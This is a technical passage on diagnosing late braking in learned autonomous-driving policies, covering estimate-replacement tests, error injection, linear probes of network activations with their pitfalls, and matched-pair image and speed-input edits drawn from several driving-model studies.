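If replacing only the distance estimate with its true value restores adequate braking, the distance estimate caused the weak braking, and the same reasoning applies to speed. If braking is adequate only when both are replaced, both estimates need correction, and the engineer can divide the error between them by the methods described earlier. If the command stays too weak even with both true values, that points to a use failure or to an error in another value in the list. In the policy that Sauer and colleagues built, for example, the distance to the van might be correct while the obstacle warning is missing, so an engineer should also replace that warning with its true value before attributing the error to the controller.

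The test assumes that each replacement changes only one thing. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset for comparing different actions from the same starting point, shows how easily this assumption fails. Its "accelerate straight" action also suppresses steering and braking, so according to the dataset's description, it should not be read as a change in throttle alone. The dataset records the control applied at every step so that users can compare it with the intended one, and the same kind of record is useful in a replacement test.

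### Why the fixed-scene result can be misleading

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with the van 45 metres ahead, but the policy estimates 18 metres per second and 55 metres. Suppose that throughout the approach its speed estimate stays 10 per cent too low and its distance estimate 10 metres too long. The policy brakes by the earlier formula, again with a 5-metre margin, and the brakes can deliver at most 8 metres per second squared. The middle column repeats the earlier results for comparison, and the last column assumes that the policy recalculates its braking continuously.

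| Estimates replaced with true values | Car holds the first command | Policy keeps recalculating |
|---|---|---|
| None | hits the van at 10.4 m/s | hits the van at 7.9 m/s |
| Speed only | hits the van at 6.3 m/s | hits the van at 6.3 m/s |
| Distance only | hits the van at 6.0 m/s | stops 4.7 m short |
| Both | stops 5 m short | stops 5 m short |

In closed loop, unlike in the fixed scene, correcting the distance alone is enough. The policy still underestimates its speed, but the van gets closer faster than the policy planned for, so each recalculation produces harder braking and the car stops in time. Recalculating does not compensate in this way for a distance estimate that is always 10 metres too long, because the planned stopping point stays 5 metres beyond the back of the van.

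How an error changes during the approach also matters. If the distance estimate were always 22 per cent too long, it would start at the same 55 metres, but the error would shrink to about two metres when the van was 9 metres away. Even with both errors uncorrected, the car would then stop 2.7 metres short, with the brakes at their limit over the last four metres. The first command is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the log of the whole approach.

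Closed-loop reruns also need fresh reference values. After two seconds of braking at 3.24 metres per second squared, the original car is 11.5 metres from the van. A corrected car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared is still 15 metres away. If the engineer feeds it the "true" distance from the original log, that value is 3.5 metres too short. Stored commands go out of date in the same way. BranchDrive's steering tests reuse throttle and brake commands from the original drive. These commands suit the situation at first but aren't adjusted for the car's new position once the paths separate.

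An engineer can also find out when a correction matters by applying it for only part of the approach. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) tests three brief corrections to a planned path this way. In a simulation built from a recorded traffic scene, the original policy hit a vehicle coming from the side, and the three corrections together prevented the collision. Removing only the first or only the second led to a crash, while removing only the third made the car pass closer to the other vehicle without hitting it. These corrections changed the path rather than a distance or speed estimate, and the result covers a single scene. But the same procedure could show whether a distance error mattered in the first second after the van came into view or only in the last.

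### Adding errors to accurate inputs

*Error injection* reverses the replacement test. Researchers start with accurate distances and speeds, add known errors, and measure when the driving gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) applies this method to a policy that learned by trial and error to drive on a simulated motorway. The policy receives the positions and speeds of vehicles from 60 metres behind to 100 metres ahead, with no camera input.

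The group added errors of up to 5 or 10 per cent of each vehicle's distance at every time step. At 45 metres, the 10 per cent setting allows errors of up to 4.5 metres, close to the average error in DeepDriving. They ran 100 one-minute scenarios for each setting and recorded no collisions. With other drivers behaving perfectly, the car's average speed was 19.87 metres per second without errors and 19.65 with errors of up to 10 per cent.

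These results provide little evidence about the standing van. Safety rules could override the learned policy, and without those rules the policy collided in 2 to 4 per cent of scenarios even when the positions were accurate. Makantasis and colleagues tested position errors only with the rules on, so the learned policy alone may be less tolerant of them. The policy's car had a target speed of 21 metres per second and the slower vehicles had one of 16, so closing speeds were low. The rules are also based on the assumption that no vehicle will stop suddenly. Zero collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 per cent.

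Errors that vary randomly from step to step partly cancel out over an approach, but a constant 10-metre error doesn't. Tests of which errors a planner can tolerate should therefore cover constant offsets, constant percentages and random noise separately. Speed also needs its own tests, because the motorway policy calculates another vehicle's speed from two successive positions. If those positions are one second apart and wrong by 5 metres in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 10 metres per second.

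### How accurate the estimates are, and which errors count

Average errors on KITTI have fallen since DeepDriving, although the tests differ. In 2015, Chen and colleagues reported an average error of 5.8 metres in forward distance for the nearest cars within about 50 metres. The 2024 method by Shahzad and colleagues has a smaller error over a longer range, but its accuracy depends on whether the detector's boxes are correct:

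| Boxes given to the distance network | Mean error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 1.36 m | 6.35% |
| Boxes from a detector | 1.62 m | 7.98% |
| Boxes from a detector, after further training on them | 1.38 m | 7.3% |

The first two rows are in effect a replacement test inside the perception system. Replacing the detector's boxes with true ones removes 0.26 metres of a 1.62-metre error, so most of the error arises after box detection. For objects within 10 metres, the mean error with true boxes was 0.75 metres. An error of that size at 10 metres changes the required braking by about 15 per cent.

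The comma.ai network described earlier estimates ego speed to within about half a metre per second on average, but closing speed is harder to calculate from a series of distance estimates. If two estimates one second apart each had an independent average error of 1.62 metres, the closing speed would be wrong by about 2.3 metres per second on average. For a car approaching the standing van at 15 metres per second, that would change the calculated braking by about 30 per cent. A good system should do better, because errors in successive frames tend to be similar and averaging over more frames helps. Video can also improve the distance estimates themselves. In the CARLA policy by Sauer and colleagues, the best version that used a series of frames had a 27 per cent smaller error in vehicle distance than the best single-frame version.

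An average error in metres can hide the cases that cause crashes. Shahzad and colleagues compared distances only for objects whose detected box closely matched the true one, so a van that the detector missed would not affect the average. False detections can also affect how two methods compare. In the KITTI test, Chen and colleagues compared their network with a conventional car detector. Both had errors of about 5.8 metres when false detections were included. Without them, the network's error was 4.3 metres and the detector's was 5.0.

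A *plan-weighted* measure avoids part of this problem by scoring each perception error according to how much it changes the plan. The simplest version runs the same controller twice on each frame, once with the estimated values and once with the true ones, and averages the difference between the commands. A false detection in the car's lane adds to the score if it causes unnecessary braking, and a missed van adds to it if the controller doesn't brake when it should. A distance error for a car parked well off the road may add nothing.

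The DeepDriving formula shows how far a plan-weighted score can differ from one in metres. With v_max at 20 metres per second, c at 1 per second and d at zero, a network that overestimates the distance to the van by 4.7 metres raises the target speed by 0.4 metres per second when the van is 45 metres away, and by 2.5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. A controller with different constants would weight the two errors differently, so the score describes a perception system together with a particular planner. It can also miss a serious error if the planner makes poor use of distance.

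### When true values make the command worse

The replacement test relies on the assumption that a planner will plan at least as well when given better information. This is usually true of a hand-written controller. Sauer and colleagues used true values to drive their car while collecting training images, so their controller had already worked with the inputs that a replacement test would supply.

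A learned planner may have adapted to errors in its inputs. Suppose the distance estimates were always 10 metres too long during training, and the planner learned to compensate. It would brake correctly for the van at 45 metres when given an estimate of 55. When an engineer supplies the true 45 metres, the planner acts as if the van were 35 metres away and brakes at 6.7 metres per second squared instead of 5. If the car had originally braked late for some other reason, this extra braking could prevent the crash and lead the engineer to wrongly blame the distance estimate.

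The results from Shahzad and colleagues suggest that components do adapt in this way. Their distance network, trained on true boxes, did worse with the detector's boxes, but further training on the detector's boxes recovered most of the lost performance. Some of that gain may have come from the 100 extra rounds of training rather than from the switch to the detector's boxes. A network that has adapted to a detector's usual errors could therefore do worse when it receives true boxes.

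Comparing planners trained on different inputs does not show how a planner trained on camera estimates would react if those estimates were replaced with true values. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) presents three variants of a driving policy, one of which learned to drive with values, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, taken directly from the simulator. That variant's performance indicates how well a planner can do when it has accurate information from the start.

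True values can be unfamiliar to a learned planner in other ways. The distance output in the CARLA policy never exceeds 50 metres, and it is also 50 when no vehicle is ahead, so a planner trained on such outputs would never have received a value of 80 metres for a distant van. The policy's distance estimate also draws on 11 frames and may lag behind a rapid change, while a value from the simulator is immediate. Replacing the estimate with the true value could therefore remove both a distance error and a delay. To test the effect of the distance error alone, the engineer can delay the true value by the same amount.

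A simple check is to run the policy with true values in ordinary scenes where it drives well. If its driving gets worse there, its response to true values near the van is not reliable evidence about the original estimates. The engineer can then move the estimates towards the true values in small steps, or retrain the planner on a mixture of true and estimated values, although retraining produces a different planner from the one that braked late.

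## Reading distance and speed from a trained model's activations

A policy with no distance output may still compute the distance to the van while computing its command. Researchers look for this distance by fitting a *linear probe* to the policy's activations. If the probe recovers the true 45 metres from the activations when the policy should have braked, a missing distance is an unlikely cause of the crash. If the probe fails, the policy may have lacked the distance, or the probe may have been too weak to find it.

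### Fitting the probe

The engineer first freezes the policy, so that its weights stay the same throughout. They then run recorded drives through it. For every frame they store each layer's activations beside the true value, such as a distance from a laser sensor or a speed from the wheels. The probe for one layer is a weighted sum:

estimate = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight per activation, and b is a constant. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this formula at every layer of a network that generates traffic scenarios, to find the layer at which each physical quantity becomes readable.

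*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (z − w · h − b)² + λ · Σ w²

where z is the true value and the first sum runs over all training frames. The second term penalises large weights. A layer can have thousands of activations, and without the penalty the probe could combine them to fit accidents of the training drives. The engineer sets λ using separate drives, and should choose the best layer on those drives too. Picking the best of 60 layers on the test drives makes the result look better than it is.

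A layer usually holds one list of activations for each patch of the image, which is too much to store for thousands of frames. Winter and colleagues average the lists over all patches in the vision layers and take the list at the last position of the prompt in the language layers. They compress each result to 128 numbers before fitting the probe. Averaging over patches discards information about where things were in the image.

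Some networks process each image separately, so the activations for one image contain no direct record of motion. To capture motion, *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) joins the features of consecutive frames, or subtracts one frame's features from the next, before fitting the probe.

### Measuring the probe's error

The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the mistake, in metres or metres per second. The *root mean squared error* gives more weight to large mistakes. R² compares the probe with a guess that is always the average value:

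R² = 1 − Σ (z − estimate)² / Σ (z − average)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average value has an R² of 0. To trace late braking, an engineer also needs the *signed error*, the estimate minus the true value, because overestimating distance delays braking but underestimating it does not.

As a baseline, always answering 20.2 km/h gives a mean error of 10.5 km/h for ego speed on the test frames that Winter and colleagues used. Their probes of three models had errors of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h (1.3 to 1.6 metres per second), while the same models' written answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. The probes' error is roughly three times that of the comma.ai network described earlier, though the two figures come from different data. For a car at 15 metres per second, a speed error as large as the probes' changes the required braking by about 17 to 21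 per cent.

Coarse categories can make a probe look more accurate than it is. Winter and colleagues also sorted speeds into three classes and scored the probes by *macro-F1*, the average across classes of a score that both missed cases and false alarms lower. Given five frames, the probes scored 74 to 82 per cent, against 33 per cent for random guessing. However, the fastest class begins at 18 km/h, so an estimate of 36 km/h for a car travelling at 54 km/h would still count as correct.

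Part of any error in a probe's estimate comes from the probe itself. Regression pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of the training data. When Winter and colleagues fitted probes to the car's speed three seconds ahead, the estimates covered a narrower range than the true speeds and were too low for fast driving. An engineer who sees a probe underestimate a fast car's speed therefore can't yet attribute the error to the policy.

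### Checking what the probe has learned

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and recording ten images per second moves only 1.5 metres between frames. If the engineer divides frames between training and test sets at random, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training set, and the probe can succeed by recognising the drive. *Driving the Wrong Way* fits its speed probes to features derived from the activations and holds out whole driving logs to prevent this. It also gives a set of features a lower score if a classifier can use them to identify which log a frame came from.

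A second check is to fit the same probe to the policy's raw input. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) study policies that receive lists of objects instead of images, and subtract the raw-input probe's score from the activation probe's. The difference shows how much easier the network has made it to read the information. This check is essential for ego speed when the policy receives it as an input. When Winter and colleagues wrote the correct speed into the prompt, the probes' scores for a single frame rose from 56–62 per cent to 95–97 per cent. The supplied number had reached the last layer, so the higher scores don't measure how well the models judge speed from images.

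Raw pixels are an easy baseline to beat for distance, but an untrained network with the same layout is harder to beat because even random layers preserve much of the image's structure. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) compared a trained network with an untrained one in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, an early probing study of driving networks. They trained the network to imitate 50 hours of driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers for three hazards: a pedestrian, a vehicle or a red light less than 10 metres ahead. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 in a second town that neither the network nor the classifiers had seen.

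| Network under the probe | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 | 50 | 42 |
| Trained to classify ordinary photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 |
| Trained to imitate driving | 47 | 81 | 75 |

Activations from an untrained network give a score of 50 for vehicles, so a score of 60 would have been weak evidence that imitation teaches a network to detect them. The network trained on photographs, not on driving, also shows most of the gain for vehicles. Testing in a new town affected the results too. In the original town, the imitation network's red-light score was 86.

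Xiao and colleagues fitted one probe to a continuous quantity, the car's angle to its lane. They did not probe for any distance in metres, and speed was an input to their networks. A warning at 10 metres, like the emergency stop described earlier, comes too late for a car travelling at 15 metres per second.

The last check is a *control task*, which trains the probe on labels that carry no real information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this for language models, giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. In driving, an engineer could give every street a random "distance" that stays the same whenever the car returns. A probe that predicts these numbers well has learned to recognise streets, and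 it may have learned real distances in the same way, for instance because traffic always queues at one junction.

A plain shuffle assigns the measured distances to training frames at random. A probe trained on these shuffled distances should do no better than a constant guess on held-out drives. If it repeatedly does better, the engineer probably made a mistake in splitting or scoring the data.

### Distance probes that read speed

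Distance and speed tend to rise and fall together in traffic. Cars in a queue are slow and close together, while cars on an open road are fast and further apart. The link is especially tight when a driver brakes steadily for a stationary obstacle. If the driver decelerates at a and stops with a margin m, the distance at every moment is

d = m + v² / (2a)

Suppose most drivers in the training data brake at 2.5 metres per second squared and stop 5 metres short. A probe could then get most distances right by reading only the car's speed. It would score very well even on drives held out from training, because those drivers brake the same way.

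This probe would fail in the case that matters, when the car is 45 metres from the van and still travelling at 20 metres per second. It would give a distance of 85 metres, and the engineer would conclude that the policy had badly overestimated the distance, even though the probe had never measured the policy's distance estimate.

An engineer can check in several ways whether a distance probe is relying on speed. They can predict distance from measured speed alone and report only the probe's improvement over that prediction. They can also test the probe within a narrow band of speeds, such as 14 to 16 metres per second, where speed is a poor predictor of distance. The cleanest test uses a simulator, which can place the van at 15, 30, 45 and 60 metres and have the car approach at four speeds for each distance. A sound distance probe's output should stay the same when only the speed changes.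 A speed probe needs the same test, but with only the distance changing.

Results from Winter and colleagues show that the concern is realistic. Their probes predicted the car's speed three seconds ahead with errors of 7.0 to 8.3 km/h, but assuming that the car keeps its current speed gives an error of only 4.1 km/h. The probes may therefore have been reading current speed rather than a planned speed. The models' written answers mixed up quantities too. When the prompt gave the ego car's speed and asked for another vehicle's speed, the models' answers had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the ego car's speed and 0.34 with the other vehicle's speed.

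### Image sets that differ in one detail

Another way to rule out such confusions is to build images in which only one thing changes. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, did this in CARLA. One pair of images might show the same road in the same weather, with a pedestrian in one image and no pedestrian in the other. They covered four concepts, each with two kinds of object or scene:

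- **presence:** whether there is a pedestrian or a traffic barrel ahead
- **count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from none to four
- **spatial relationship:** which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on
- **orientation:** whether a pedestrian or bicycle is facing left or right

The object stood 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera, with 500 images for each answer at each distance. The group fitted separate probes for each distance at every layer of six models that process images and text, all with fewer than four billion parameters. Two of the six are versions of the same model, one of them with extra training on driving questions. For most concepts, the group trained the probes on images from eight simulated towns and tested them on images from a ninth.

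From the middle of the vision layers onwards, the probes detected the pedestrian and the barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres. They were less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, especially for the barrel, probably because it is smaller and rarer in training data. The drop in accuracy arose in the vision layers, and the language layers recovered only part of it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second has to begin a comfortable stop about 45 metres from an obstacle, which is within the range where the probes were less accurate.

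Orientation was hard to read. Probes on averaged activations predicted it poorly for the pedestrian at every layer and somewhat better for the bicycle at short range. The model with extra driving training showed broadly the same patterns as the others.

These results are of limited use for tracing a distance error. Theodoridis and colleagues varied the distance but did not use probes to estimate it. Because each distance had its own probe, high scores at 10 and 20 metres don't show that the same pattern of activations signals a pedestrian at both. The main images were also synthetic, so the group tested the probes for pedestrians at 5 metres on real photographs from nuScenes. The presence probes were right for 82 to 98 per cent of 168 images, and the count probes for 62 to 90 per cent of 52 images.

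The group then compared the models' answers with new probes on the activations that produce each model's answer. If the model and the probe both did badly, they called it a *perceptual failure*, because the information was not linearly readable at the last layer. If the probe did well but the model answered wrongly, they called it a *cognitive failure*. When InternVL3.5, one of the six models, was asked which blinker was on at 5 metres, its accuracy was close to chance, while the probe's was close to perfect.

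In the earlier list of verdicts, perceptual failure is closest to a wrong or missing distance, and cognitive failure is closest to a use failure. The match is loose because the models were choosing words rather than driving. The probe had also learned from 800 labelled images of the same question at the same distance, while the model answered without such practice, so some of the gap between them may reflect the probe's training.

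### Depth and camera speed in general vision models

Driving policies often build on vision networks first trained for other purposes. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) froze several such networks and trained a small network to recover depth and camera movement from their features. The table shows results on DL3DV, a collection of videos of large, cluttered scenes.

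| Frozen model | Depth error (lower is better) | Camera movement score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, which processes single images | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA, which learned from video | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| WAN2.1-14B, which generates video | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R, trained to reconstruct 3D scenes | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Depth could be read from the features of single images about as well as from V-JEPA's video features, but camera movement was much harder to recover from the features of separate images. A policy built on a single-image network may therefore have usable depth information but need a later part of the policy to work out ego speed from several frames.

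These scores don't measure metric distance or speed. Huang and colleagues rescaled every scene to a standard size before scoring depth, and scored the direction of the camera's movement but not how far it moved, so a model could get full marks and still make the shared scale error described earlier. The reference values also came from another network, so they contain that network's errors. *InternVideo-Next* (2025) tests depth on real roads, using KITTI and a small readout from a frozen video model, and reports results comparable to those of Video Depth Anything, a specialised depth network.

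Studies disagree about which layers make motion easiest to read. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) reports that camera motion is most accessible at a fairly early layer of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder and harder to read in later layers. Plots in *What, Where, and How* (2026) show the camera's path emerging in the deeper layers of V-JEPA 2. Winter and colleagues could often read speed best from a layer before the last. An engineer who probes only one layer of a new policy could easily miss information about speed.

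The probes by Winter and colleagues come closest to measuring the ego speed that a driving policy needs. Giving Qwen3-VL, a general model, five frames instead of one raised the probe score from 61 to 77 per cent. Shuffling the four earlier frames lowered it by less than one point. The amount of change between frames may be enough to estimate speed, whatever their order, but a policy would need the order to tell whether a vehicle ahead is approaching or pulling away.

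Other vehicles' speeds were much harder to read. The six general models scored between 29 and 50 per cent, and guessing would score 33. Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model, reached 61 per cent, although its score for ego speed was no better than Qwen3-VL's. Training on driving data may teach a model to separate other vehicles' motion from its own. However, Alpamayo-1.5 had trained on data derived from nuScenes, the source of the test images, so its score may be too high.

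### Comparing late and normal braking

An average probe error doesn't explain a particular late brake. The engineer has to find out whether the estimates were worse when the policy braked late than when it braked on time. Cercola and colleagues include hazard and range readouts in their diagnosis of Alpamayo-1.5. For a policy with several recorded late brakes, the comparison could run as follows:

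1. Find the frame in each late approach where braking should have begun.
2. Match it with frames from normal approaches that have a similar true distance, speed, obstacle and lighting.
3. Apply the same probe to both groups, after training it on other drives.
4. Calculate the average signed error in each group and subtract:

excess error = average error before late braking − average error before normal braking

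Suppose the van is 45 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Before normal braking, the probe gives 47 metres on average, a bias of 2 metres. Before late braking, it gives 57 metres. The excess error is 10 metres, which suggests the policy used a distance of about 55 metres. With a margin of 5 metres, the earlier formula gives a deceleration of 4.0 metres per second squared instead of 5.0. If the policy commanded about 4.0, the distance error is large enough to account for the weak braking. If it commanded 1.0, something else must have gone wrong too.

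The engineer should treat each approach as one observation, however many frames it has, because errors in neighbouring frames are similar. With 20 late approaches whose errors have a standard deviation of 6 metres, the average error is uncertain by about 1.3 metres. The engineer could then clearly detect an excess of 10 metres, but not one of 2 metres.

Running the comparison for both quantities gives a provisional verdict:

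| Distance estimate before late braking | Speed estimate before late braking | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than in normal cases | As in normal cases | The distance was wrong |
| As in normal cases | Lower than in normal cases | The speed was wrong |
| Too short by some percentage | Too low by the same percentage | Both were wrong, with a shared scale error |
| As in normal cases | As in normal cases | Use failure, or an error in another quantity |

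In the last row, the engineer should check the van's own speed before settling on a use failure.

Matching is important because late braking often happens in unusual scenes. If the van was carrying a ladder at dusk, the probe may fail simply because its training drives contained nothing similar. Jeon and colleagues compared the seconds before collisions with the average over whole drives. In one of their policies, the signal for the nearby vehicle became clear only in the last second before impact. But vehicles are closer just before a collision than on average, so part of that late rise might also appear in close approaches that end safely.

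### Why neither a poor nor a good score settles the matter

A poor score can mean that the activations contain the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In the blinker test, averaging the activations over the whole image removed information that the network contained, and probes in the vision layers scored close to chance. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the probes for the best model reached about 85 per cent at 5 metres, on a scale where chance is zero.

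The choice of unit can have a similar effect. The van's width in the image and the height of its wheels below the horizon are both proportional to 1/d, so a network might well store 1/d instead of d. Suppose one activation holds 1/d perfectly, no other activation helps, and the test distances are spread evenly from 5 to 50 metres. The best linear probe for d then has an R² of only 0.71, and it puts the van at 36 metres when it is actually at 45. A linear probe for 1/d would make no error. Engineers should fit probes to d, 1/d and time to contact before concluding that a policy has no usable distance estimate. A policy that brakes by time to contact may not need a distance in metres.

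*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that a more flexible probe can find information that a linear one misses. But with enough layers and training data, a flexible probe could itself learn to estimate distance from the features, much as a depth network does from pixels. Its success would then be little evidence of what the policy had computed. Huang and colleagues controlled for this by training the same small network on features from DINOv2, which processes each image separately, so any combining of information across images had to happen in the probe.

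In the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, only a weighted sum separates the last layer's activations from the choice of word, so they argue that any information a weighted sum cannot extract from that layer can no longer affect the answer. This argument is weaker for distance in a driving policy, because by the last layer the policy may have already combined distance and speed into a braking value and no longer need either one separately.

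A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the distance to choose a command. The engineer fits the probe using only the activations and the true distances, so the score would be the same if the later layers didn't use the distance at all. Winter and colleagues found a similar gap between probe scores and model answers in InternVL2.5, a general model. The probe classified ego speed with a score of 76 per cent, while the model's own answers scored 23 per cent, worse than guessing.

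More training can show that such information was usable. When Winter and colleagues retrained only the language layers of Qwen3-VL, leaving the vision layers unchanged, its score for ego speed rose from 41 to 89 per cent. The vision layers had already been supplying enough information, but the language layers had not turned it into correct answers. Retraining changes the model, though, so it can't show what the original one relied on. To find that out, researchers have to alter the distance information in the original model's activations, for example by using a probe's weights, and see whether the output changes.

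## Changing the obstacle or the speed input and measuring the plan

To test what a policy's braking depends on, an engineer can run the policy on a *matched pair*, two inputs that are identical except for one difference, such as whether the van is there, how far away it is, or what speed the policy receives for its own car. Any difference between the two plans then comes from that change.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the random starting values that the Alpamayo models refine into a path. Different starting values alone can move the path. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), who also ran the pedestrian and barrel probes described earlier, measured this movement in *ReactBench-AD* at about 0.7 metres on average over the first four seconds. They therefore used the same random seed for both runs in each pair.

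### What the plan should do

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the policy plans the next four seconds. On a clear road, it plans to travel 60 metres. The table shows how far the policy should plan to travel with the van ahead if it brakes by the earlier formula with a 5-metre margin, and how far three faulty policies would plan to travel instead.

| How the policy treats the van | Van at 60 m | Van at 45 m | Van at 30 m |
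|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance and speed | 43.6 m | 37.5 m | 25.0 m |
| Distance 20 m too long | 48.0 m | 45.0 m | 40.0 m |
| Takes the van to be rolling at 10 m/s | 58.2 m | 57.5 m | 56.0 m |
| Ignores the van | 60.0 m | 60.0 m | 60.0 m |

The policy that overestimates distance brakes too gently, but its plan is still 8 metres shorter when the van is 30 metres away than when it is 60 metres away. The policy that wrongly estimates that the van is moving is harder to recognise, because its plans are only 2 to 4 metres shorter than on a clear road. An engineer who tested a single distance could easily conclude that this policy hadn't detected the van.

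### Which image cues set the distance

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon pasted objects into road images and changed their size and vertical position independently to see which cue depth networks use to estimate distance. The four networks they tested relied on vertical position and ignored apparent size. The networks also only partly accounted for changes in the camera's tilt, so a small tilt disturbed their distance estimates. These networks are several generations old and output depth rather than a plan, so a newer driving policy may rely on different cues.

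An engineer can run the same test on a driving policy. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a van 45 metres away is 44 pixels wide and touches the road 27 pixels below the horizon. The engineer enlarges the van to 67 pixels, its width at 30 metres, but keeps its wheels touching the road at the same height in the image. A policy that estimates distance from the van's size should now plan 25 metres of travel, while one that uses the van's vertical position should still plan 37.5 metres.

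If the policy receives several frames, the engineer has to enlarge the van by the same factor in all of them. The van's width and its rate of growth then both increase by that factor, so the time to contact stays the same. A policy that brakes by time to contact should therefore keep its plan, as should one that uses position. To tell the two apart, the engineer would have to change the rate of growth.

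### Policies that follow the speed they receive

Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon (2019) described the *inertia problem* in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings of human driving, a car that is standing still is usually still stationary a moment later. A policy trained to imitate those recordings can learn to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. This is a form of the causal confusion described earlier. The policy could also brake late for the van for the same reason, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second is usually still travelling at about that speed a moment later.

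Li and colleagues tested how strongly the planner VAD depends on its speed input. They first damaged the images while keeping the speed correct, then changed the speed with the images intact. The table gives the plan's average distance from the human path, the collision rate, and an object detection score, where higher is better.

| Change to the input | Distance from human path | Collisions | Detection score |
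|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Half the true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |
| Speed of zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

When the planner received blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its average plan was only 9 centimetres further from the human path. When the group supplied a speed of 100 metres per second, the plan was 306 metres from the human path after three seconds. A car at that speed covers 300 metres in that time, so the planner was doing little more than multiplying speed by time.

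A plan should change when the speed changes, but it is worrying that the images mattered so little. That result depends partly on the test data, nuScenes, where, as noted earlier, a planner can often match the human path without any camera input. Li and colleagues did not separate out scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead, so their results show that VAD relies strongly on speed but not how it would respond to the van.

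*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reliance in models that write out their reasoning before they plan. Its training set had about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. The models received images, plus text giving the car's current motion, past positions and route. The researchers trained separate versions of one model on different parts of this information. The table gives each version's nuPlan score over three seconds, where higher is better.

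| Information the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, current motion, past positions, route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Current motion, past positions, route | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, reasoning, current motion, route | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images, reasoning, route | 57.7 | 81.3 |

The version without images did about as well as the full version, colliding in 2.45 per cent of scenarios compared with 2.15 per cent. This comparison alone doesn't show that the full version ignores its cameras, because a model that never received images has to plan without them. So Song and colleagues also changed the images given to the full version after training. Its scores barely changed when they gave it images from a contradictory scene or replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one. The high scores of the version without images also suggest that the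 test seldom required a model to react to something visible.

The group also added a false sideways velocity, equal to 10 per cent of the car's speed, to the motion data in 300 scenes. The end of the plan moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as it would have moved if the plan had followed the false velocity exactly. In another test they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still fitted the scene, but the plan turned the other way.

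Both changes concern direction, so they don't measure braking, but an engineer could use the same ratio for forward speed. Suppose the policy receives 16.5 metres per second instead of 15. On a clear road, its four-second plan grows by 6 metres if it follows the false speed exactly. With the van at 45 metres, a policy that brakes by the formula brakes harder at the higher speed, so its plan grows by only 1.3 metres and the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.2. If the ratio stays near 1 with the van in view, the policy is extending its current speed and barely responding to the van.

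Song and colleagues argue that a sound policy would use its images to correct a false velocity. That is debatable, because a car's speed sensor is normally more accurate than an estimate from video, so a policy could reasonably trust it. Relying heavily on measured speed becomes a fault when it keeps the policy from responding to the obstacle.

### Removing pedestrians and adding hazards

Two groups have edited real photographs to test how driving models respond to an obstacle. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies, including Alpamayo-1.5, on 246 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real drives. The group removed a pedestrian from each image and filled in the background. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones.

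In most of these scenes the car was standing still, so a plan that didn't react was usually correct. Yang and colleagues therefore reran every scene with supplied speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. They counted a case as calling for a reaction if the plan made without the pedestrian passed within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. They counted the response as avoidance if adding the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased its clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases that called for a reaction (1.9 per cent) showed avoidance.

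A plan can shift in response to a pedestrian without becoming safer. Before adding the false speeds, the group found 121 cases in which the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre. The plan's clearance from the pedestrian grew in 43 of these cases and shrank in 42. The plans of one policy, SimLingo, moved towards the pedestrian more than twice as often as away. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so the unfamiliar look of real images may partly explain this.

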